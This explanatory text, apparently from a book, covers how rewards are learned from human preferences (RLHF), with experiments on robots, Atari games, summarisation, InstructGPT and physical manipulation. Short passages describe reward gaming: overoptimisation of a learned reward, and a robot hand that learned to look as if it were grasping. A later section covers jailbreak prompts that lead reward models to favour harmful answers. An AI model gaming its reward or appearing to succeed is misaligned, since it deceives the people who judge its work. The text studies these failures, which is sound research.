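# When learning a reward from human preferences succeeds, and when it fails

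## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains AI systems using people's judgements of their behaviour. People pick the better of two things a system has done, or of two answers it has written. Developers fit a scoring function to those choices and then train the system to score highly on it. The method suits tasks in which good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and video games, and from 2019 they applied it to large pretrained language models, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) how the field has since grown into a broader suite of "post-training" techniques, meaning everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on text.

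Training of this kind uses a function fitted to a limited number of people's answers in place of the developers' actual wishes. High scores on that function are useful only when they go together with the behaviour the developers wanted.

### Policy, reward and return

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as a video frame or the angles of a robot's joints, and takes an action. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, which in modern systems is a neural network. The *reward* is a number for each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour. A learning algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

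All of this presupposes a reward, such as the score in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers tasks where the reward is harder to specify, such as a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one. A simple approximation will often produce behaviour that maximises the formula without doing the task as intended. A person could demonstrate some tasks, but could hardly demonstrate the movements of a machine with many joints and an inhuman shape. Scoring every step by hand would take too long, because these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So Christiano and colleagues trained a network to supply the scores, using human judgements on less than 1% of what the agent did.

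### The training loop

The 2017 method trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, in a loop. The reward model takes an observation and an action and returns a number, the learned reward.

1. The policy acts in its environment and produces long recordings of behaviour.
2. A program cuts pairs of segments out of the recordings, each one to two seconds long. An evaluator watches both clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program drops the pair.
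3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model to agree better with the evaluator's choices.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its return, with the reward model's scores in place of a reward from the environment.
5. The changed policy behaves differently, and new segments of its behaviour go to the evaluator.

In practice these processes run side by side, each feeding the next.

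The evaluators were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were given a sentence or two about each task and told to choose the clip "in which better things happen". For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the first criterion was whether the robot's centre moved to the right, and height broke ties. Contractors working on Atari games first played the game for five minutes. They had to judge only what the clip showed, not how the agent had got there, and took three to five seconds to answer an average question. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to compare two clips consistently than to score one consistently.

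Some pairs of clips are more useful to compare than others. The team fitted several reward models to different random samples of the evaluators' answers and used the models' average as the learned reward. They then asked evaluators to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

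Returning to the evaluator in step 5 is important because new comparisons keep the reward model fitted to the policy's current behavior. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the tennis-like game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

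Two papers from 2012 used earlier versions of this loop. *APRIL*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, was motivated by swarm robotics, where an expert can neither write down a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour but can still rank what the robots do. The agent demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against the best so far, and the agent updated its model of the expert's preferences. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small test problems. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used comparisons between pairs of short snippets instead of whole runs, although the expert was simulated. Christiano and colleagues drew on both papers and scaled the idea up to deep networks and real people. Roboticists still use the loop. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot arm learns the same way, except that a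 vision-language model, which processes both images and text, replaces the human evaluator.

### From choices to numbers

Fitting the reward model requires a link between something nobody can observe, how good a segment is, and something an evaluator does, which is press a key. The link is the choice formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model after a paper of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (return of A − return of B)))

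The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns. The probability of choosing A is one half when the returns are equal, and it approaches one as A's return rises above the other segment's. The number β, the choice sharpness, sets how closely an evaluator's choices follow this difference. When β is near zero, the evaluator picks each segment about half the time, and when β is very large, the evaluator almost always picks the segment with the higher return. Christiano and colleagues wrote the formula without β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

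Suppose the reward model gives segment A a return of 3 and segment B a return of 1. The difference is 2, so the formula predicts that the evaluator will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 1/1.135 ≈ 0.88, or about 88% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, calculating the chance that one player beats another from the gap in their points.

Fitting means finding parameters for the reward model that make predictions like this one agree with what evaluators chose. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

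loss = −Σ [ m(A) × log P(A preferred to B) + m(B) × log P(B preferred to A) ]

Here m(A) is 1 and m(B) is 0 if the evaluator chose A, the values are reversed if the evaluator chose B, and both are one half for a tie. For a clear choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. In the worked case it is 0.13 if the evaluator picks A, as expected, and 2.13 if the evaluator picks B. The less expected the choice, the larger the correction to the reward model. Picking A pushes the two returns slightly further apart, with a weight of 0.12, while picking B pulls them together with a weight of 0.88. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, an old and well-understood statistical method, used here with a neural network that computes the rewards.

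The reward model learns to score every frame of video, although evaluators only compare clips. It can do so because the return in the formula is a sum over steps. Across many clips, the fit improves when the model gives higher scores to the kinds of moments that recur in preferred clips. The fit doesn't fully determine the reward. For example, adding the same constant to every step doesn't change the differences in return between clips of equal length, so the researchers fixed the average at zero by convention.

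Evaluators also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the better option is obvious. Under the plain formula, the chance of a "wrong" answer approaches zero as the gap in returns grows, and at a gap of 10 it is about one in 22,000. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × P + 0.05. This lowers the 88% in the example to 84% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. It also limits how much a single wrong answer can add to the loss. At a gap of 10, a wrong answer adds 10 under the plain formula and no more than 3 under the amended one.

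### The same method for language models

A language model is also a policy. The observation is the prompt and the words written so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and a complete response takes the place of the video clip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to pretrained language models, with evaluators picking the best of four continuations of a text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), evaluators instead compared pairs of summaries.

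The task was to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a nervous twenty-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. In one model's summary, the writer is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. In another, he is cycling there for his first date ever and is nervous and excited. An evaluator picks the summary that better conveys the post to somebody who will read nothing else. The reward model is itself a language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number. It takes the post and a summary as input and scores the summary as a whole, so the return of a response is its single reward. The choice formula and the loss are unchanged.

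Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the task from summaries to almost any kind of instruction and produced InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the pretrained model GPT-3 learned to imitate them, which gave the starting policy. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since an ordering of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Finally, the policy was trained by reinforcement learning on the reward learned from these comparisons. Developers can repeat the cycle with responses from the newly trained policy, but most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from policies that had only learned by imitation, so the feedback was less closely tied to the policy being trained than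 in the robot experiments. The overview of RLHF in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) has the same main parts: a Bradley–Terry reward model, reinforcement learning, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

That penalty needs explaining. The starting policy already writes fluent text, and unrestrained pursuit of the learned reward can wreck it. When Ziegler and colleagues trained for cheerful-sounding text, they expected incoherent output without some constraint. So developers train the policy on an adjusted reward:

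learned reward of y − (1/η) × log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. The logarithm is large when the trained policy is much more likely than the starting policy to give the response. Its average over the trained policy's responses is the *KL distance* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number η is the optimisation strength. Raising it shrinks the penalty and gives the learned reward more weight. Published papers usually report the penalty's coefficient, 1/η.

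Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing into one kind of response, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in some of their tasks, where the evaluators judged only style.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known result that shows how η works. The policy that does best on the adjusted reward gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(η × learned reward), so a larger η makes it favor responses with higher learned rewards more strongly. If two responses are equally likely under π₀ and have learned rewards of 3 and 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring one 62% of the time at η = 0.25, 88% at η = 1, and more than 99.9% at η = 4. These percentages are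 the same even if the 3 is an error in the learned reward.

Direct preference optimisation uses this result in reverse. If rewards determine the best policy, the log ratio between the trained and the starting policy can replace the reward in the choice formula. Developers fit the policy directly to the comparisons with the cross-entropy loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

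A developer can also use a learned reward without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses to the same prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) contrasts this use, where the reward model only selects among responses, with its use as a source of training signal. Selection still shifts behaviour away from the starting policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, computed the KL distance as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for the better of two responses, 1.8 for the best of 16, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. The method requires generating n responses for each one used, but it lets the experimenter increase optimisation in small, known amounts.

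### What counts as success

Success means the trained policy does well on the target, which is what the people training it want it to do. Neither a high learned reward nor a reward model that accurately predicts evaluators' choices counts as success. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) similarly defines a solution as a policy whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions.

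Success is easy to check when the target can be expressed as a number, called the true reward. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the on-screen score, trained agents on comparisons, and then graded them by the score, on which most did well. Gao and colleagues created a true reward by using a large reward model in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and tracked both the learned and the true reward during optimisation. They use the term *overoptimisation* for optimising a learned reward so much that the true reward falls while the learned one keeps rising.

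The method is meant for tasks where no true reward exists, so people have to judge the finished policy. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to grade a model with the same group of evaluators whose answers trained it. Good marks from that group show that the policy has fitted their answers, but not whether those answers captured what the developers cared about.

### Why anyone should expect it to work

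The case for expecting success has five premises.

1. There is one clear target. The people training the system want something definite enough for one behaviour to be better than another by its standard.
2. Evaluators' judgements track the target. When they call one response better, it usually is better by that standard.
3. The choice formula describes how evaluators choose, at least roughly, so that a reward fitted with it reflects their judgements.
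4. The learned reward stays accurate on the behaviour that the trained policy will produce, including behaviour that no evaluator has compared.
5. Optimisation stops before it exploits the errors that remain in the learned reward.

If all five premises hold, a policy trained on the learned reward should do well on the target. Clear aims, sound judgement and a suitable formula give a reward that is accurate for the behaviour evaluators have seen, provided they have answered enough questions. Training then leads the policy to behave in new ways, so the reward must also be accurate for behaviour they haven't seen. Since no fitted function is exactly right, it also matters how strongly training optimises the policy for the learned reward.

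Researchers have explicitly stated parts of this argument as assumptions. Leike and colleagues assumed that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They deliberately set aside the question of whose intentions the system should learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the choice formula as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss, rather than as a law of psychology. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* warns that preferences change over time, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

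The method can also work when a premise is somewhat false. For example, evaluators who occasionally make random errors may do little harm, and the 10% allowance already accounts for such errors. The rest of the text therefore examines how far, and in which direction, reality can depart from each of the five premises before the trained policy stops doing what people want.

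## Where it has worked: behaviour that is easy to judge and hard to specify

Human comparisons are one possible source of reward, and often not the best one. A developer who can write the reward as a formula doesn't need to ask anyone, and one with plenty of good examples may do well enough by training the system to imitate them. Which source suits a task depends on four easily confused properties.

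A task is easy to *specify* when someone can write a formula over the system's observations and actions whose value is highest for the wanted behaviour. It is easy to *demonstrate* when a person can perform it, or steer the machine through it, well enough to be worth copying. It is easy to *judge* when a person can tell which of two attempts is better. It is *checkable by a program* when code can determine whether a finished attempt succeeded.

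A task that is easy to judge is often hard to perform or to score with a formula. Most listeners can hear that a violinist is out of tune, though few could play the passage. A proof checker accepts or rejects a complete proof in a formal language but does not score a promising partial proof, so a checkable task may still lack a formula that guides learning before the task is complete.

| Task | Easy to specify | Easy to demonstrate | Easy to judge | Checkable by a program |
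|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Pong | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A backflip by a simulated one-legged robot | only with effort | no | yes | only with effort |
| Summarising a personal story | no | yes, with uneven results | yes | no |
| Peeling an apple with a knife held by a robot | no | yes, by remote control | yes | no |
| Proving a hard theorem in a formal language | no | no | no | yes |

Comparisons help most with tasks like the backflip, which is easy to judge but hard to demonstrate or specify. They help little with the theorem, because a person who can't follow a proof can't tell which of two attempts is better, and the checker can at least verify which is valid. Summarising and peeling lie in between. People can demonstrate both, but they may recognise an attempt better than any they would produce, so their judgement can still add something to imitation.

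### Is judging easier than doing?

Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed in their research programme that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, meaning that it takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If they are right, people can train a system to do things they couldn't do themselves. Learning from demonstrations is more limiting, because the demonstrator has to know roughly the best way to act, and a system that copies a person doesn't usually become much better than that person.

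Part of the saving comes from having the learning algorithm do credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions led to a good or bad result. Someone who watches a robot land on its head can mark the outcome down without knowing which joint pushed too late. The algorithm finds the cause by trying many variations.

The assumption that judging behaviour is easier than producing it is most plausible when the outcome is short, complete and visible, as with a jump or a paragraph. Leike and colleagues noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception. Anyone can produce a "yes", but a person who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether it is correct. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. That seems right when the flaws in an explanation are easy to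 see, but it is less obvious when the explanation is persuasive and wrong.

The assumption also requires only that judging be easier than doing, so judging may still be hard. Reviewing a long program takes less work than writing it, but reviewers still miss bugs. The trained policy will do well only if evaluators are right often enough, no matter how much harder it would have been to do the task themselves.

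### Simulated robots and video games

The showpiece of the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues was a simulated robot's backflip. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". An evaluator answered about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulation that ran faster than real time. The robot learned to flip backwards, land upright and do it again.

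The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height, its backward slide and the work done by its joints, weighted 0.3, 0.05 and 0.1 respectively. Nobody could have worked out those weights just from the idea of a backflip. The formula produced a flip, but OpenAI described it as much less elegant. This is one anecdote, and the researchers were both evaluators and critics, but it shows that "hard to specify" can mean that a formula exists but finding a good one takes longer than answering the questions.

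Christiano and colleagues taught two more behaviours in the same way. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. After about 1,300, an agent in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background disrupted this.

Behaviours like these have no built-in reward, so the team also ran tests on tasks that have one, hiding it from the agents that learned from comparisons. They tested three sources of reward: the built-in reward, comparisons by people, and simulated comparisons in which a program always picked the clip with the higher built-in reward. The simulated comparisons let the team distinguish between performance lost to human error and performance lost by learning from comparisons.

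On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the built-in reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the built-in reward, perhaps because the fitted function also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before high reward. The evidence for human feedback is weaker, since each human result comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of five. On two of the tasks, one of the researchers gave the human answers.

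Two changes to the tasks affect how to read these results. In the standard versions, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal even without a reward. The team removed such endings, so the agent had to learn from the comparisons that falling is bad, which made the test harder and fairer. They also removed the penalties for large torques (twisting forces at the joints), because evaluators can't see torque in a video. That was reasonable, but it means the near-match with the built-in reward was shown only for goals that are visible on screen. An engineer who wanted to limit wear on the motors would have needed another way to teach that.

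The seven Atari games were harder. People answered 5,500 comparisons per game, and the agents learned a good deal on most games but did not consistently match agents trained on the game score. With simulated comparisons, agents matched or nearly matched score-trained agents on BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 answers, reached that level slowly on Seaquest, and never reached it on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often did only about as well as a set of simulated comparisons 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggested mistakes, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours as possible reasons.

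Human judgement had an advantage on two tasks. In Enduro, an agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. Evaluators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and agents trained on their answers beat agents trained on the actual score with the same learning algorithm. On Ant, a four-legged robot, agents trained on human comparisons clearly beat those trained on simulated ones. Evaluators had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to consider its speed only after that. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and less useful.

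These evaluators departed from the built-in reward in a way that helped the agent learn, a practice known as reward shaping. An answer therefore does not have to match the true reward on every clip to be useful for training. When the agent has not yet scored, an answer that favours a step in the right direction can teach it more than one that accurately reflects the lack of a score.

Human comparisons worked poorly in Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. Agents trained on them never got past the first level, although agents trained on simulated comparisons eventually performed almost as well as those trained on the game's score. This was probably because the human evaluators saw clips of under two seconds, which were confusing to watch. The game is not hard to judge for someone who sees enough of it, so the difficulty of judging a task can depend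 on what the evaluator sees. In the robot experiments, longer clips made each comparison more informative but took longer to watch.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of human labour, which would cost only $36 at the US minimum wage, and that computing cost about $25. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) then combined comparisons with expert demonstrations on nine games. The agents beat pure imitation on seven games and surpassed human play on two, without using the score in training. This supports learning from people's judgements over copying their play, since the demonstrations gave the agents a start and the learned reward took some of them past the demonstrators.

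### Summaries and instructions

ROUGE, a standard formula for scoring summaries, is a poor measure of their quality. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched their evaluators' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a model trained by imitation. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

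Human judgement had not worked well in the first attempt either. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that evaluators preferred summaries made of sentences copied whole from the source, because the researchers had only asked them to ensure accuracy. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had learned to copy. For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues gave their evaluators detailed instructions as training, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. The evaluators agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

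The study collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and measured how often evaluators preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the comparisons, won 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate authors' summaries won 43%. The models trained on the comparisons wrote longer summaries, which could account for some of their success. After a correction for length, one with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of the time. It also did well on news articles, which its summarisation training had not included, and nearly matched a model trained on news summaries.

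These results show only that learning from comparisons worked better than imitating Reddit users, who write summaries quickly and for free. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they could not afford the obvious control, which was to spend the same effort on excellent demonstrations and train a model to imitate them.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on a much wider range of requests when they trained InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well applicants spotted harmful responses. The training data held about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and 33,000 for rankings. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering, where a program can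 often score the answer.

On new prompts, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better when its prompt includes examples of the task, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The most informative test of the method compares the largest InstructGPT with a model of the same size that learned from the contractors' demonstrations but not their rankings. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time, so the rankings added a good deal to imitation.

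Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The researchers attributed this mainly to the collections favouring tasks that are easy to score automatically, which were a small part of what customers wanted. By this explanation, extensive training on those tasks didn't make up for the lack of training on tasks that only people could judge.

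Most of these win rates come from the same kind of judgement that trained the model. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model had not just fitted the tastes of 40 people. InstructGPT also did better on most of the more specific measures. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, it made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. It wrote fewer toxic responses when told to be respectful, but was not clearly less biased. It also lost some skill on standard tests such as French-to-English translation, until the team mixed some pretraining text back into its training.

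### Rewards from programs, rubrics and other models

Developers of language models have since moved much of their reinforcement learning to rewards that need no human judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes using fixed rules to score answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and reward models meant to capture human preferences to score responses to more general requests. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a similar split, but where no program could check the answer, as in creative writing, the model itself compared pairs of responses against rubrics, written lists of what a good response should do.

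Both designs follow the table above fairly closely. A program that checks the final answer to an equation isn't affected by fatigue or style, so there is little reason to have a person judge it instead, but no such program exists for a letter of condolence. Rubrics and AI judges change who does the judging, but somebody still has to decide what the judge should look for. Comparison has remained a useful format even where people no longer make each comparison themselves.

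### Knives, toast and drawers: physical robots

Learning from preferences is harder with physical robots than with simulated ones, because physical robots can't run trials faster than real time and a bad movement can break things. Recent projects therefore tend to start with a policy that can already do part of the task and use people's judgements to refine it.

People can see how well something has been peeled with a knife, but they struggle to write down what makes a peel good. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) first trained a robot arm to imitate 50 to 200 peeling strokes that people had performed by remote control. An expert then labelled the recordings, sorting the thickness of the peel into six categories twice a second and scoring each whole peel from 0 to 9. Because these labels were ratings rather than comparisons, the reward model learned to predict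 numbers directly and needed no choice formula. A second network then learned small corrections to the arm's movements, mainly from the moments with the highest rewards.

Success rose from 60% to 100% on apples and from 80% to 100% on potatoes. With only five trials per condition, those increases could easily be luck. The rise in the average quality score on apples, from 3.8 to 7.1, is better evidence of a real improvement. Both kinds of label seemed necessary. On apples, a reward based only on thickness gave 40% success and one based only on the overall score gave 0%, both below the original policy's 60%.

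Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, asked evaluators to name the qualities that mattered to them and compare robot attempts on each one, instead of judging which attempt was better overall. If one robot arm moves a slice of toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, people find it hard to pick the better attempt overall, but they can easily say which was cleaner and which was more careful. A single reward model took the name of the quality as an extra input, with the usual choice formula applied to each quality separately. For the toast task, 295 pairs of attempts yielded 1,477 judgements of individual qualities, under 41 different labels.

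Across four physical tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, comparing attempts on named qualities beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average. Torne and colleagues found that answers about which attempt was better overall were too ambiguous to train a good policy on these tasks. Rewarding only complete success also worked poorly. Robots trained that way to set the table learned where the plates belonged but often dropped them there. Overall preferences did much better in a simulated task of moving objects into containers, with 73% to 79% success, compared with 84% for named qualities and 4% for imitation. Asking only which attempt is better overall seems to fail when attempts are good in different ways, rather than on robots in general.

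People can also express a preference without being asked for one. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that practises while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong. They treated each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot was about to take. The robot still learned from a reward for finishing the task, but that reward was too coarse on its own, so they used the preferences to reduce the credit given to mistakes made before a takeover. They did not fit a separate reward model to the preferences. Average success across five tasks rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and success on assembly, the most difficult task, rose from 10.0% to 62.5%.

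Another option is to learn in simulation. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) combines a prior guess at the reward with a correction learned from preferences. Policies trained this way in simulation were then moved to a real robot arm without further training. They succeeded in 70% of attempts at pushing an object and 85% of attempts at picking one up and moving it to a target.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained one general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, to avoid collecting new judgements for every task. The model learned partly from comparisons, but a program made them, for instance by pairing an expert's attempt with a failed one, or a normal video with a version that runs partly backwards. In the paper's tests, robots that learned using the model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative in each category.

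Other groups have since used Robometer, a large general model, as a baseline. In *Event2Reward* (2026), half an hour of training on real robots with Robometer's reward gave 37.8% success on precise insertion tasks and 81.7% on other handling tasks. At least within that half hour, a reward built from about a minute of human labelling per task did better on both, at 60.0% and 90.0%.

*CriticHack* (2026) trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer's reward raised success from 10.8% to 17.5%, while a plain reward for completing the task raised it to 20.0%. The policies trained on Robometer also went for the wrong object more often, and Robometer gave those failures high scores, even though Liang and colleagues had trained it on mismatched videos and instructions so that doing the wrong task well would earn no reward.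 When a program can check whether the right drawer is open, a learned reward has to be very good to be worth using.

### What the successes have in common

In the clearest successes with human evaluators, the evaluators could see what mattered. They could watch the robot flip, read the summary beside the post, or look at the strip of peel. Failures appeared when evaluators could not see enough to judge, as with the short clips of Qbert, or a robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping an object.

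Researchers also worked to make the judging easy. They decided that Ant's evaluators should put standing upright before speed. Summary evaluators had much the same task in 2019 and 2020. The 2020 model summarised where the 2019 model had copied, in large part because of better instructions and supervision, along with larger models. Asking about cleanliness and care separately replaced a confusing question about toast with several simple ones. How easy a task is to judge therefore depends partly on the task and partly on how researchers ask the question, what they show evaluators and how they train them.

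These successes depended on how the systems were trained as well as on good judgements. The 2017 agents needed new comparisons throughout training. The summarisation models improved with moderate optimisation of the learned reward and got worse with too much. The peeling robot kept its original policy and learned only corrections to it, and versions without this restriction did far worse. The people in these experiments judged behaviour close to what the finished system would do, which made their answers a much better guide to it.

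## Is there one clear target to learn?

The first premise behind learning from comparisons is that the people training a system want something definite. A target is clear when it meets three conditions. First, evaluators apply the same criterion when they compare two behaviours. Second, the criterion ranks the options consistently, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Third, the system's actions do not change the ranking, for example by changing what people want.

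Evaluators can disagree even when the target is clear. Two evaluators who both want a robot to land on its feet may answer differently because one of them looked away, and averaging over more answers will reduce such errors. But if one wants a safe landing and the other a spectacular one, collecting more answers will only give a more precise estimate of the split between them.

### A backflip and a harmless answer

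A backflip is a clear target. People who have been told to look for a full backward turn and an upright landing will rank most pairs of clips the same way, and watching the robot won't change their idea of a flip. Clear targets aren't always simple, and the researchers needed two hours to write a formula for this one. A good summary is often a clear target too, even though a program can't check for it. A program can check that a response has fewer than 100 words, but that doesn't settle which of two short responses is better.

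Sometimes a target is clear only because someone decided how to make a trade-off. For example, Christiano and colleagues told evaluators of the four-legged robot to prioritize standing upright over speed.

Chatbot developers face a harder trade-off when they want answers to be both helpful and harmless. If a user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign, a list of tools is more helpful, but a refusal is more harmless. Each criterion is fairly clear on its own, but nobody can rank the two answers without deciding which criterion matters more.

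Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied this conflict using a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, part of which evaluators had judged for helpfulness and part for harmlessness. At first there was little conflict, because the harmlessness part consisted mostly of prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. A reward model trained on both parts learned to score responses to dangerous requests by harmlessness and responses to ordinary ones by helpfulness. Two criteria can therefore make one clear target if the reward model's input shows which one applies.

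To remove the clue, the researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs. One trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both preferred the harmful response in 25.1%. Because the researchers created much of the conflict, these figures show what can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

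### A good short story

Evaluators who judge fiction by their own criteria can prefer different writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers to compare short literary excerpts by trained writers with excerpts by AI models, without saying which was which. When the AI had received only instructions and examples, the 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing favoured the human excerpts for quality, with odds of almost eight to one. The 516 other readers, all college-educated, favoured the AI's excerpts, with odds of about 1.8 to one. Agreement on quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the others. Careless answers could explain the low agreement among the other readers, but not why the two groups had opposite preferences.

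Lay readers and experts also give different reasons for their judgments. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow, while experts talked more about the narrator's perspective and inner life. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno fitted a separate model to each of 101 readers of stories, using features such as sentence length and thematic variety. The readers fell into two clusters. The mostly lay cluster gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the mostly expert cluster gave more weight to the development of themes and changes of feeling. The experts and lay readers came from different datasets with different stories and rating scales, which may explain some of the gap.

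A model can still improve when the target is unclear, because some changes make a story better by almost everyone's criterion. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on an author's complete works, both groups of readers came to favour its excerpts over the human ones, with estimated win rates of 58% among trained readers and 70% among the others.

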